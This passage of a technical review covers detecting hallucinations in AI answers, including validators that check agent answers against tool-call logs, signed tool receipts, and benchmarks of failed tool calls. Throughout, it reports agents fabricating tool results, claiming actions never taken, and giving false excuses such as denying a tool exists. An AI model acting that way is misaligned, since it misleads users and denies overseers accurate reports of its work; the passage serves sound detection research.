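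| Type of error | Share found |
|---|---|
| Evident baseless information | 75.8% |
| Subtle baseless information | 82.9% |
| Evident conflict | 15.8% |
| Subtle conflict | 18.3% |

The figure for subtle conflicts comes from only 339 characters, compared with more than 8,000 for evident conflicts. The detector's method explains why it does worse on conflicts than on invented details. An invented detail usually has nothing similar in the source, while a conflict by its nature has a close match. In one case, the source reported that a pharmacists' association opposed laws that require or prohibit taking part in executions, and the answer claimed that the association had "urged laws" prohibiting it. The detector passed the word "urged" because the surrounding text was so similar.

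Conflicts make up about 17% of the highlighted characters in this test, so a detector can miss most of them and still have a respectable overall recall. Yamada and Arase do not break down LettuceDetect's results by type, so these rates may not be typical of all classifiers. The rates are still a good reason to distrust any checker that relies mainly on similarity, especially for dates, doses and prices, where a wrong value often appears in an otherwise accurate sentence.

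Prompted judges seem to have more trouble with discourse errors, which are errors in how statements connect, such as a pronoun that points to the wrong person. *InFi-Check* asked models to sort texts into three error types or "no error". GPT-4o correctly labelled 90% of semantic errors, such as a wrong person or action, but only 51% of discourse errors. OpenAI's o3 scored 88% and 39%. In some of these failures, the model detected an error but named the wrong type. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly labelled only 15% of discourse errors but recognised 84% of all the faulty texts as faulty.

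### The best results of late 2026

LLM-AggreFact contains 29,320 test claims from 11 collections with human labels, including RAGTruth. By November 2026, the five highest published averages all belonged to decision models, which answer a fixed question with a probability and write no text. The best was nimble-v4-max, from Bespoke Labs, at 79.45%. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51% for GauntletScore, a system they sell that combines two decision models with a general language model. Its 95% interval is 78.5% to 80.5%, so the result does not show that it is more accurate than nimble-v4-max.

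Checkers with similar averages can suit very different uses. Hobbs and Hinson also ran the three component models alone on a sample of 2,992 claims:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General language model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

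The decision models accept a third of unsupported claims. The general model accepts a fifth, but it wrongly rejects about twice as many supported claims. Combining the three models improved on the general model alone by only 0.4 points, which could be due to chance.

Balanced accuracy is also a poor guide to how many flags will be wrong. In the RAGTruth part of the test, only 1,269 of 16,371 claims are unsupported. GauntletScore caught 90.8% of them and wrongly rejected 15.1% of the supported claims. This makes about 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 false ones, so about two-thirds of the flags were wrong according to the labels. Some of those false alarms are probably real errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed.

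Doubtful labels limit what any checker can score. On ExpertQA, one of the 11 collections, all the leading systems score about 60%, which may reflect the labels as much as the checkers. *FaithLens* (2025) tests its detector on a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact for this reason. FaithBench, a collection of labelled summaries, instead lets annotators call a hallucination questionable, benign or unwanted, as Belikova and Rykov describe. Reducing those labels to a single score requires deciding whether a checker should flag harmless additions.

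Newer judges can also be precise when errors are rare. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested checkers on 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers, in which experts had found 20 hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of them with a false alarm rate of 0.3%, or three or four reviews. A version of Qwen3-32B trained for the task caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews. An editor might prefer the trained model if catching every error matters more than the time it takes to read those 272 reviews. With only 20 hallucinations in the test, the true catch rates could be quite different.

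### Long sources

Automatic judges do worse on longer sources. On TRIVIA+, the plain judge's F1 fell from 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for sources over 5,000. The trained Mistral 7B's F1 fell further, from 0.73 to 0.50. The plain judge ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models may lose less.

More recent results on LLM-AggreFact show a smaller drop. Decision model A scored 80.2% on sources under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 or more, while GauntletScore went from 81.0% to 77.4%. The mix of collections differs between the length groups, which may explain part of the drop. Both benchmarks put all sources above about 800 words in one group, so they can't show how accurate a checker is on a 200-page contract.

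Checking a summary one sentence at a time seems to help detect unsupported claims. In the news collection AggreFact-CNN, each item pairs a full article with a summary of several sentences that is usually right except for one detail. GauntletScore, which checks each sentence separately, caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, and decision model A caught 21. Hobbs and Hinson attribute about half of the cases that only GauntletScore got right to this sentence-by-sentence checking.

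Some detectors can't process long sources. ReDeEP, which examines a language model's internal workings, could not process 14% to 22% of the answers in TRIVIA+. LettuceDetect's limit of 4,096 tokens was enough for RAGTruth, whose longest example has 2,632 tokens, but not for the longest source in TRIVIA+, which has 94,000 characters.

### Detectors trained on answers from 2023

A classifier trained on RAGTruth learns what the errors of 2023 models look like, and newer models may make different ones.

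Planted errors provide the clearest evidence that this matters. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Mistral 7B reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval after training on its examples, for which GPT-3.5 had written wrong answers on request. After training on natural errors, the same model reached only 67% on RAGTruth and 66% on TRIVIA+. Deliberately wrong answers apparently have a recognisable style, which the model could learn without learning to check the source. A detector trained on natural errors from 2023 could be relying on similar clues, which would stop working when models write differently.

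A detector's flags would also become less reliable if errors became rarer. Annotators found faults in about 30% of RAGTruth's summaries. Hobbs and Hinson report that the newest models from four leading companies had rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on Vectara's leaderboard of October 2026, though the leaderboard used different articles and an automatic detector. Suppose a detector catches 80% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 40% of the answers are faulty, 84% of its flags are correct, but if only 8% are faulty, that share falls to 41%.

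Kovács and Recski tested LettuceDetect only on RAGTruth, which contains answers from older models, so its score of 79% may not hold for current models, and how far it would fall is unknown. Researchers still test on old answers. Jia and colleagues, for example, report their best result, an AUC of 0.879, on answers by Llama 2. Before using such a detector, a developer should have people label a sample of the system's own recent answers, then set the threshold on part of that sample and measure the errors on the rest.

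## How can an answer be checked against the record of what tools returned?

A program can compare the answer with the execution log, which lists every tool call that ran, its arguments and the payload it returned. The checkers described so far compare a claim with a source text without checking that it is the right text. Suppose a user asks for the temperature in London, but the assistant queries a weather service for Manchester and reports the result, 14°C, as London's. If the payload contains only the number, comparing it with the answer won't catch the error, but the log shows the wrong city in the call's arguments. The program can also use the log to find claims that no tool call supports, such as "I have cancelled your appointment" from an assistant that never called the calendar.

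A log can also help a developer find the cause of a wrong answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, lists evidence, tool use, memory and later reasoning as places where the failure may have started.

### The four parts of Gurram's validator

Gurram tested agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Most of these tools always return the same payload for the same call, so Gurram could rerun a call to find out what the agent should have seen. A validator, which is an ordinary program with no language model in it, then checks the log of each attempt (a trace) in four parts:

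| Part | What the validator requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Every call that the request needed ran, in the right order. | The agent never queried the weather service. |
| Parameters | Each of those calls ran with the right arguments. | The call named Manchester, not London. |
| State | The changes made to stored data are exactly those the request called for. | The agent booked a slot that was already taken. |
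| Answer | Every required value is present, and every checkable value comes from the correct payload or the request, or follows by simple arithmetic. | The payload contains 14°C and the answer gives 18°C. |

An answer is correct only if it passes every part of the check that applies. Otherwise, the validator gives it the first label that fits from a fixed list. The label "fabricated" covers answers that state values or a completed action when no call ran, and answers that claim a change, such as a booking, that never succeeded. If an answer invents a value after a successful call, the label is "wrong answer values", which also covers answers that only leave out a required value, so neither label alone gives a hallucination rate.

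The validator needs to know which calls a request required. Gurram found that the calls stored in the benchmark's files contradicted the request in 360 of the 945 tasks that the validator could check, for example by naming a different product or number of forecast days. Gurram therefore worked out the required calls from the request itself. Using the stored calls would have lowered the agents' measured accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%.

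A check that doesn't use the log can miss many wrong answers. In an experiment, Gurram replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a plausible wrong one, such as another city or patient, and compared the result with a normal run of the same task. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% according to the validator. The rise was only 2.5 points when three language models judged the answers by majority vote without the log.

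### One model at 63.4% and 5.6%

Gurram re-scored 33,583 traces from 13 agents, each a different language model running in the same software. Only 20,910 of the traces had full logs. The rest, including all those from open-weight models, had little more than the final answer.

The earlier scores came from text matching. The benchmark stored a reference for most tasks, but the reference only described the task (for example, "Weather analysis for Mumbai") and did not contain the answer. An answer passed if it contained the start of the reference or one of its first few longer words, so "Weather" could be enough. The table gives both scores for the seven models with suitable logs.

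| Model | Correct by text matching | Correct by the validator | Labelled "fabricated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3% | 77.1% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2% | 69.3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.2% | 66.3% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 60.8% | 56.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.3% | 47.1% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.6% | 32.7% | 12.1% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 63.4% | 5.6% | 51.0% |

Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 94% of these traces. Its answers named the right city or event, which was enough to pass text matching, but about half of them reported results that no tool had returned. The two scores also rank the models quite differently. O3-mini moves from sixth to first, though its scores come from only 35 tasks, compared with 306 for each other model.

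### Eighteen disagreements with human labels

Three people had labelled 100 of the traces as correct or incorrect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.877. The validator could check 85 of these and agreed with the majority on 67, a kappa of only 0.53. This low agreement does not necessarily count against the validator, because the annotators had judged the answers against the same task descriptions that the text matcher used and could not tell whether a reported temperature had come from a tool.

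An adjudicator then compared the 18 disputed answers with the payloads that the correct calls return. The payloads supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none, and the other two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool and described a plausible result. In four others, the agent had rightly refused to book an occupied slot or cancel an event that did not exist, and the annotators had marked the refusal wrong because, in the reference, the action took place.

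This is good evidence that people need the log to label such answers, even when they agree closely with one another. It is weaker evidence that the validator is accurate. The adjudicator used the same payloads as the validator, which likely favoured the validator, and nobody rechecked the 67 cases where the validator and the annotators agreed. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of four tool-calling benchmarks, used a better procedure for human labelling, in which annotators read the whole sequence of calls and changes as well as the final outcome.

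### Results reported without a call

Gurram also measured how often each of the 13 models reported a tool's result without running any tool. Because some logs were missing, Gurram used a separate rule for this measurement that flags a trace if no tool output reached the model but the answer still asserts a result or an action. Refusals, empty answers and statements of intent do not count. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini-2.0-Flash at 38.5%.

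These rates come from the runs with planted wrong arguments, but the planting is very unlikely to explain them, because it altered only calls that were about to run. The rates are probably too low. When a language model labeled the 734 traces without a call, its labels matched 96.4% of the rule's flags, but the rule had caught only 66.3% of the cases that the language model flagged. Using a slightly adjusted version of those labels, the rate for Gemini-2.0-Flash is 65.5%.

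Most of these answers reached the user because of the harness, the software that passes text between the model and the tools. The harness didn't make a model stop after requesting a call, and if the model went on to write an answer, the harness delivered it without running the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 proprietary-model traces in which no tool ran. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of its traces in this harness, and in 93.5% when the harness used the model's built-in call format.

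The rate therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and anyone who publishes a rate needs to name both. A developer could prevent most of these answers by making the model stop after each call, or by rejecting an answer that follows a call that has not run. But the models also differed within the same harness. GPT-4o called a tool in all 50 of its runs. Among traces without a call, the judge found an invented result in 28 of 30 for GPT-4.1-mini, but in only 29 of 120 for GPT-4o-mini.

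A model that skips its tools can also look robust. An earlier version of the study reported that Gemini-2.0-Flash rejected 95% of the planted errors, but the model had made almost no calls in which an error could be planted.

### The limits of simulated tools

Gurram could replay tool calls because the tools were simple programs. Gurram replayed 10,396 stored payloads, and all came out the same apart from run dates in forecasts. Replay fails when the data change between runs, as they did in the simulated calendar because several sessions shared it. For the calendar, the validator used the payload that the agent had received. A saved payload is enough to check the values in an answer, but not to determine what a call that never ran would have returned.

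The validator also relied on requests that followed 38 fixed templates, with separate code to read each template. Gurram wrote that code while looking at some of the same data, and real customers do not write in templates. The harness also hid the tools' parameter names from the models, which caused many calls to fail. In a rerun that showed the names, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

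Simulation probably did not cause the invented results. In a pilot with 80 different tasks, four OpenAI models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. All the models in the study are now old, and newer ones may rarely make this mistake.

### A check without known answers

A simpler check needs no simulator. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, require every identifier, file path and number in an answer to appear somewhere in the tools' output. With ent(a) for the set of such items in an answer a, and out(τ) for those in the tool outputs of a trace τ, the rule is

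for every e in ent(a): e is in out(τ)

Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where functions and classes were defined in 16 public Python projects, and gave them tools to list folders and read files. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly, but none of its answers satisfied the rule. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the models recalled popular code from training. The share of correct answers fell from 52% for the most popular projects to 24% for the least popular, which supports this explanation, although the projects also differed in size and complexity.

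The rule can reject a correct file path that a model pieced together from two folder listings, if the full path appears in neither. It also passes any refusal, because a refusal names nothing to check. When a stricter prompt told the models to answer from the evidence or decline, more answers passed, but most of the increase for the two larger models came from refusals.

A language model judge that read the full traces accepted only 6.4% of the answers, while the rule accepted 20.9%. The two methods gave the same verdict on 77.6% of traces, so about 2.5% of answers passed both. The rule therefore rejected more than half of the answers that the judge accepted, which contradicts Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that passing the rule is necessary but not sufficient for the judge to accept an answer. The kappa of 0.09 thus reflects real disagreement as well as the rarity of accepted answers.

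### Errors after a successful call

A log can show that the right call ran and returned good data, but checking the answer still requires comparing its wording with the payload. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) collected 48,741 labelled examples in *ToolHACE* to train and test detectors for this task. Each example contains a request, the available tools, the calls, the payloads and an answer, and belongs to one of five classes.

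| Class | Main definition | Nearest term used so far |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The answer is faithful to the payload and addresses the whole request. | Faithful answer |
| Answer mismatch | The answer gives a value that the payload contradicts. | Conflict |
| Overgeneration | The answer adds content that the payload does not support, without claiming that a tool did anything. | Baseless addition |
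| Missing tool | The answer refers to an action or ability that no available tool can supply. | None |
| Undergeneration | The answer omits information that the request called for. | Omission, which is not a hallucination |

The team produced the errors in three ways. In the first, a language model edited a correct example, following instructions for a particular class of error. In the second, a program altered the payload and usually left the answer unchanged. In one example, a correct answer converted a printing colour to the screen values 184, 147 and 115. The program changed the payload's values to 95, 72 and 54, so the answer no longer matched, and the team knew which words were wrong without annotation. In the third, four small open models wrote 9,163 new answers from real payloads. Two language models labelled these answers, and GPT-4o checked those that both had flagged and a sample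 of those on which they differed.

Ten annotators then reviewed 50 examples each. They accepted 97% of the labels for correct answers and for undergeneration, 96% for mismatches, 93% for overgeneration and 90% for missing tools. These figures may be somewhat high because the annotators reviewed existing labels.

The planted errors also contained clues that could let a detector recognise them without reading the payload. In 99% of the missing-tool examples, the answer ended with a sentence that began "Would you like". Ivanov and colleagues reworded these endings, put similar offers into correct examples, and gave the assistant the tools to carry those offers out. Length was another clue, because overgenerated answers were long and undergenerated ones short. To remove it, the team kept some of those answers and changed the payload or request to make them correct.

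Detectors trained on documents had trouble with tool output, especially mismatches. The F1 scores below measure how well the detectors located the wrong words. A marked span counts if it closely matches the labelled one, and the scores cover only faulty answers whose class the detector had identified correctly.

| Detector | Training data | Mismatch | Overgeneration | Missing tool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
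| Kimi 2.6, prompted | None for this task | 56.1 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 67.8 |
| LettuceDetect, larger version | RAGTruth | 10.7 | 55.2 | 66.8 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | RAGTruth | 22.1 | 54.8 | 56.0 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | ToolHACE | 71.8 | 83.5 | 81.6 | 79.0 |

The low scores for mismatches fit the earlier finding that a detector can miss a wrong value in a sentence that otherwise resembles the source. At the simpler task of classifying whole answers, Qwen3.5-2B trained on RAGTruth averaged an F1 of 72.0, against 65.9 for the prompted Kimi. Training on documents therefore helped a detector identify answers that contain errors more than it helped locate the wrong words.

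Training on ToolHACE raised the score for whole answers to 95.4, but this score is hard to trust. Most training and test errors came from the same editing procedures, and Ivanov and colleagues had already found two shortcuts, so there may be others. Errors that models made naturally would be the best test, but the team does not report separate scores for them.

### Three definitions of "missing tool"

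The same paper defines its "missing tool" class in three ways. Under the main definition, an answer belongs to the class if it refers to an action that no available tool can perform. The prompt for the judges that labelled the natural answers instead describes the class as factual content "not grounded in a tool response". The prompt for the language models tested as detectors covers both invented facts, such as names and dates, and unrequested offers of further help.

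The choice changes the labels. Suppose the online shop's assistant can look up orders and send emails, and a customer asks whether order 5512 has shipped. The payload contains only the status "shipped".

| What the assistant adds | Main definition | Detector prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "It left on 3 May." | Overgeneration | Missing tool |
| "I can email you this status if you'd like." | Correct, because an email tool exists | Missing tool |
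| "I can book you a courier if you'd like." | Missing tool | Missing tool |

The offer to send an email is the same kind of example that the team added to the correct class to remove the "Would you like" shortcut. A prompted detector that follows its instructions will flag the offer and be marked wrong. The prompted models' scores on this class, and on correct answers, may therefore understate their ability, while a model trained on the examples can learn the rule used to label them.

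The same problem weakens a comparison between planted and natural errors. Missing tools make up 32.2% of the planted errors and 23.3% of the natural ones, and Ivanov and colleagues treat the similar distributions as evidence that the planted errors are realistic. But the judges who labelled the natural errors used a different definition, so the two percentages measure different things.

Even under the main definition, the class combines two faults. "I have booked you a courier" is a hallucination in the sense used here because it implies that a booking tool ran when none did. An offer to book a courier misleads the customer about what the assistant can do, but it doesn't present anything as a tool's output.

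### Signed receipts

All of these checks assume that the log is genuine. A signed receipt is a record of one call that a program signs with a secret key, so that nobody without the key can forge it. In the system that Basu describes, the software that runs the tools writes a receipt after each call. It contains an identifier, the tool's name, the time, the number of results, a few key facts from the payload, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short code computed from data that changes if the data change. The signature is

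signature = HMAC(key; identifier, tool name, input hash, output hash, time)

where HMAC is a standard way to compute such a code with a secret key. The model never sees the key. It receives the payload and the receipt's identifier, and it has to label each claim in its answer with the receipt that supports it. A program then compares the claim with the receipt. If the answer reports five emails and the receipt records three, the program flags the count.

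Basu tested this on 1,200 answers with planted errors and 600 without. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never ran, 91.3% of false reports that nothing was found, and 87.6% of wrong counts. It wrongly flagged 4% of the answers without errors. The planted references used identifiers that did not exist, which a simple lookup should always catch, but a real assistant is more likely to write "I checked your inbox" with no identifier. Basu's report that the system caught 91% of all errors is also doubtful, because the six error types had equal numbers of cases and their separate rates average 87.2%.

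Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the formula includes neither that number nor the key facts. Someone could therefore alter either one without invalidating the signature, though a comparison with the original output would reveal the change. Developers have adopted the idea anyway, and ZeroClaw Labs' *Module tool_receipts* documents an optional version in which each session gets a new key.

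*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing into a separate process between the agent and its tools, so that a compromised agent cannot reach the key. Another program looks for claims of completed actions in the answer and checks whether a receipt shows that the action succeeded on the right file, address or other target. In a test on 60 traces, accuracy was 58.3% without receipts and 76.7% with them. The program caught 25 of 26 false claims either way. Receipts cleared 11 true claims that it would otherwise have flagged, but it still flagged 13 of the 34 sound answers, seven of which accurately reported that an attempt had failed. A prompted 12-billion-parameter model given the list of executed calls scored 80.0%, so interpreting what an answer claims remains difficult even with receipts.

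How much a receipt proves depends on who signs it. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) argues that the company running an agent could forge receipts made by its own software. Figuera proposes that the service receiving the call sign the receipt instead, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. Figuera acknowledges that a call that never happens leaves no receipt, that a service could collude with the company, and that services currently have little reason to take part. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026), a draft technical standard, lets both the agent and the party that delegated the task sign. xkumakichi warns that two signatures do not establish "that the record is true".

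For ordinary hallucinations, an unsigned log that the model cannot edit is probably enough, because the usual problem is a mistaken answer, not a forged record. Signatures become useful when the customer and the company disagree about what happened. Even then, someone must have kept the tool's output, because the receipts that Figuera and xkumakichi propose contain only hashes of it. A hash can prove that the saved output is unaltered, but nobody can read a bank balance or a shipping date from it.

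## What do models report when a tool fails, returns nothing or does not exist?

A failed tool call makes hallucination easier to measure. For example, if an account service returns nothing usable for a fictional account, any balance in the answer is unsupported, so a checker only has to look for a balance.

Task-success scores lose this advantage. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) disturbed different stages of tool use in 15,456 cases with seven models, and disturbed tool output did the most damage. But a success rate doesn't distinguish a model that admits the tool failed from one that invents a result, because neither has completed the task.

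### A benchmark of calls that cannot succeed

Sethi and colleagues built a benchmark that scores only what the model reports after a failure. It covers 16 fictional internal systems, including banking, stock control, flight status and medical results. Each system has one tool, and every question asks for an exact value that only this tool can supply. The software forces the model to call the tool, then substitutes an unusable payload for the result. The model can retry but gets the same payload each time. The benchmark has 1,024 items, with eight questions for each of eight types of failure in each system.

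Two of the eight types are signalled failures, meaning the payload's status field contains "error". The other six are unsignalled, meaning the status is "ok" but the payload has no usable value.

A judge gives each answer one of four labels. The table applies them to answers about the garbled balance "#Zx!!" and splits fabrication into its two forms.

| Label | Example answer | Counts as fabrication | Counts as dishonest |
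|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | The service returned an unreadable value, so the assistant can't give the balance. | No | No |
| Unfaithful refusal | "I am not able to access account balances." | No | Yes |
| Hedged | The balance appears to be #Zx!!, but this may be corrupted. | No | No |
| Fabrication, invented value | "The current balance is $4,182.30." | Yes | Yes |
| Fabrication, repeated value | "The current balance is #Zx!!." | Yes | Yes |

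With N for the number of failed calls, N_F for fabrications and N_U for unfaithful refusals, the two rates are

fabrication rate = N_F / N

dishonest rate = (N_F + N_U) / N

The second rate depends on the answer's content, not on the model's internal state, so "misreporting rate" is a safer name for it.

### Signalled and unsignalled failures

Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers in the main experiment, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled them. Under a short prompt of the kind a company might use, which told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, the misreporting rate was 14.10% (97 of 688 items). Of these 97 answers, 96 were fabrications and one was an unfaithful refusal.

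The rate varied greatly by type of failure. Each row below covers 86 items. The neutral prompt leaves out the instruction about using the tool's value.

| Failure | What the tool returns | Misreported, company-style prompt | Misreported, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server error | Status "error" and an error code | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Timeout | Status "error" after a time limit | 0.0% | 1.2% |
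| Redacted | "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Corrupted | Unreadable text in place of the value | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Stale | Outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| Wrong structure | No field that answers the question | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Empty | No usable data, such as null | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Truncated | Text that stops before the value | 3.5% | 8.1% |

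Sethi and colleagues conclude that whether a failure is signalled matters more than any other factor. Under the company-style prompt, the model never misreported a signalled failure, while its misreporting rate averaged 18.8% across the six unsignalled types. But the types also differ in what they leave for the model to repeat. A redacted or corrupted payload has something where the value should be, while a timeout has nothing. Empty and truncated payloads are a fairer comparison with a timeout, and the model misreported those in only seven and three of 86 cases, respectively. A cleaner experiment would send the same payload once with the status "ok" and once with "error". The team proposes something similar as future work, in which software would convert unsignalled failures into signalled ones before the model sees them.

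The effect of the prompt is less certain. The misreporting rate was 10.17% with the neutral prompt and 12.06% with a stricter version of the instruction, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. For three other models, adding the instruction raised fabrication rates by 6 to 17 percentage points, which is better evidence that it does harm.

The team also read the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for building assistants that use tools. None specified what a model should do when a tool fails. With the prompt from CrewAI, one of the nine, the misreporting rate was 24.67%. That run used a simpler procedure and all the questions, so the rate isn't directly comparable with 14.10%.

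Models invent details much less often when the tool works. In Soni's tests, where every call that ran returned a value, 19 models added invented details in 0.13% to 2.42% of the tasks that needed a tool. These tests used different models and tasks from the tests of failed tools, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much the failure itself adds to the rate.

### Repeated values and false excuses

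Counting a repeated value as fabrication is debatable. The account service did return "#Zx!!", so an answer that attributes this string to the service passes the "according to" test, while an answer that gives the invented balance of $4,182.30 fails it. The customer can see from the useless string that something has gone wrong, but not from the invented balance.

The published rates combine invented values with values repeated from the payload, so the 45.3% for redacted payloads may include many answers that simply repeated "[REDACTED]". Repetition is more dangerous when the value looks normal. If a payload contains last year's balance marked as expired, an answer that gives it as the current balance will mislead the customer as badly as an invented one. A more useful scheme would separately count invented values, visible garbage, old values presented as current, and missing data read as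 zero or "none".

The hedged label turned out to be almost unnecessary. Only one of 5,111 answers gave a value with a warning.

An unfaithful refusal gives no value, but it still makes a false claim. For example, an assistant may say "I am not able to access account balances" when it has a tool for that purpose. This hides the fault, so a customer may stop asking, and a developer who reads the conversation may mistake a broken service for a sensible restriction. A false statement about what the assistant can do is not a hallucination in the sense used here, because it isn't attributed to any retrieved material. The refusal does become a hallucination if it blames a privacy policy that doesn't exist, because it then invents a source.

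Recognising a false excuse requires knowing what the tool is for. In 336 of the 1,024 items, the question fell outside the tool's description, so a model was right to decline for that reason. The judge tended to label such refusals unfaithful. A human annotator reviewed ten of these labels and rejected all ten, so the main results exclude the 336 items.

That review was part of the 30-answer validation sample, which one person labelled. The reported 94.4% agreement covers only the answers within the tool's scope and is consistent with 17 matches out of 18. The annotator and the judge agreed on all ten fabrications in the sample, so the fabrication counts are probably sound, but the sample is too small to establish the judge's error rate. The judge also came from the same model family as the main model. The team tried a second judge but dropped it because it never used the label for unfaithful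 refusals.

These limits affect the exact percentages more than the difference between error messages and redacted values, which is too large for a few wrong labels to explain. The percentages come from one 2025 model using simulated tools, so they don't estimate how often assistants misreport in real use. That rate also depends on how often real tools fail without an error message.

### The retrieval status line

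Sethi and colleagues then tried to prevent misreporting by adding to the prompt. The most effective addition required the model to begin with the line "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". This cut misreporting from 97 answers (14.10%) to six (0.87%). The model stopped misreporting on 92 items and started on one.

Telling the model to verify the payload, without naming a failure state, left the rate at 4.51% or 6.54%, depending on whether the instruction replaced the original one or was added to it. The team argues that models need an approved alternative to answering. That is plausible, but the successful instruction also lists what counts as a failure, including empty results, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape. The list covers most of the benchmark's failure types. The team tested the instruction on eight held-out systems, but these contained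 the same failure types, so it is unknown how well the instruction works on failures that the list omits.

It helped less in other settings. With CrewAI's prompt, the rate on the held-back systems fell from 28.29% to 6.09%. The rate also fell with the prompts of two other frameworks, from 13.41% to 3.56% for LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% for smolagents.

The status line can also alert other software to a failure. At least 99.69% of the answers marked FAILED were honest reports, while 45.8% to 49.1% of the answers that left out the line were fabrications. A developer could reasonably block any answer that lacks the line.

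The benchmark can't measure whether the instruction also makes models reject good data, because every payload was unusable. A model that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score. Before adopting the instruction, a developer should also test it with working tools and count how often the model rejects good data.

### Empty results read as findings

An empty result can mean that nothing matches the search, that the tool has failed, or that the search was wrong. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, treated it as a failure. Singh gave four models 30 routine business questions and replaced each payload with an empty list, a null, an unfamiliar error code or a record with only an identifier. Each replacement had a status code that means success. Singh excluded 84 of the 480 runs, mostly because the model kept calling the tool until it hit a limit, and labelled 56.6% of the remaining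 answers as fabrication and 43.2% as honest.

Much of that difference comes from the definition of fabrication. When the tool returned null for a user's profile, one model replied that no profile data was available, and Singh gives this as an example of fabrication. Another reply, that the assistant was unable to retrieve the profile, counts as honest. The first reply could wrongly suggest that the company has no data on the user, but that is a much smaller fault than inventing a phone number.

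The right label also depends on the question. One of Singh's questions was whether a customer had any returns or cancellations last year. A working database would normally return an empty list if there were none, so "none found" is a fair report of the search. But an empty list doesn't justify answering "$0" to a question about an account balance. The judge's instructions listed both "no transactions found" and a balance of $0 as examples of fabrication, so the 56.6% includes some answers that a reasonable reader would accept.

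This mistake can be harmful when the search itself is wrong. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, describes a factory-data assistant built on the model Qwen3-32B. A user asked about defects at the bonding station, whose identifier was S4, but the model searched for "BOND-1", an identifier it had made up. The database returned no rows, and the model reported that the station had no recorded failures and excellent quality. The station actually had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

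The tool call worked, and the database accurately returned no records for BOND-1. But that result was not about the bonding station, so it couldn't support a claim about the station. As with the weather query for the wrong city, a checker needs the call's arguments to find the mistake, and here it also needs the list of stations.

Chethan also says the answer cited overheating during curing and charted the types of failure, which is hard to reconcile with a summary in which the model reported no defects. If the answer contained both, the model must have invented the chart too, because the search had returned nothing to plot.

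Across 72 tool calls in six simulated industries, the same model invented 43% of the identifiers it searched for. The share fell to 0% when the software accepted only identifiers from a list for that site, a result the restriction almost guaranteed. The restriction is still useful, although a model could choose the wrong station from the list. A tool could also signal the failure by returning "unknown station" instead of an empty table.

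### Missing and irrelevant tools

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested models that had no suitable tool. They took 296 tools from an existing benchmark and wrote a question for each that only that tool could answer, such as one asking for the current time in a particular village. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A language model judged whether each response contained a hallucination.

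The team compared versions of the same models with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The reasoning versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 had been trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. Qwen3 has a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off.

| Model | No tool, ordinary | No tool, reasoning | Irrelevant tool, ordinary | Irrelevant tool, reasoning |
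|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% | 74.3% | 54.7% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 5.4% | 36.2% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 8.8% | 46.6% | 50.7% |

The test with irrelevant tools counts any response in which the model tries to use the irrelevant tool, so its rates don't measure how often models invent results. A model could call a calculator by mistake and then report that the call didn't help, which would tell the user nothing false. The test without tools is closer to measuring what models report, because its typical failure is to make up both a tool and its output. Soni found something similar in two small models that ran no tools but still attributed plausible values to a named tool.

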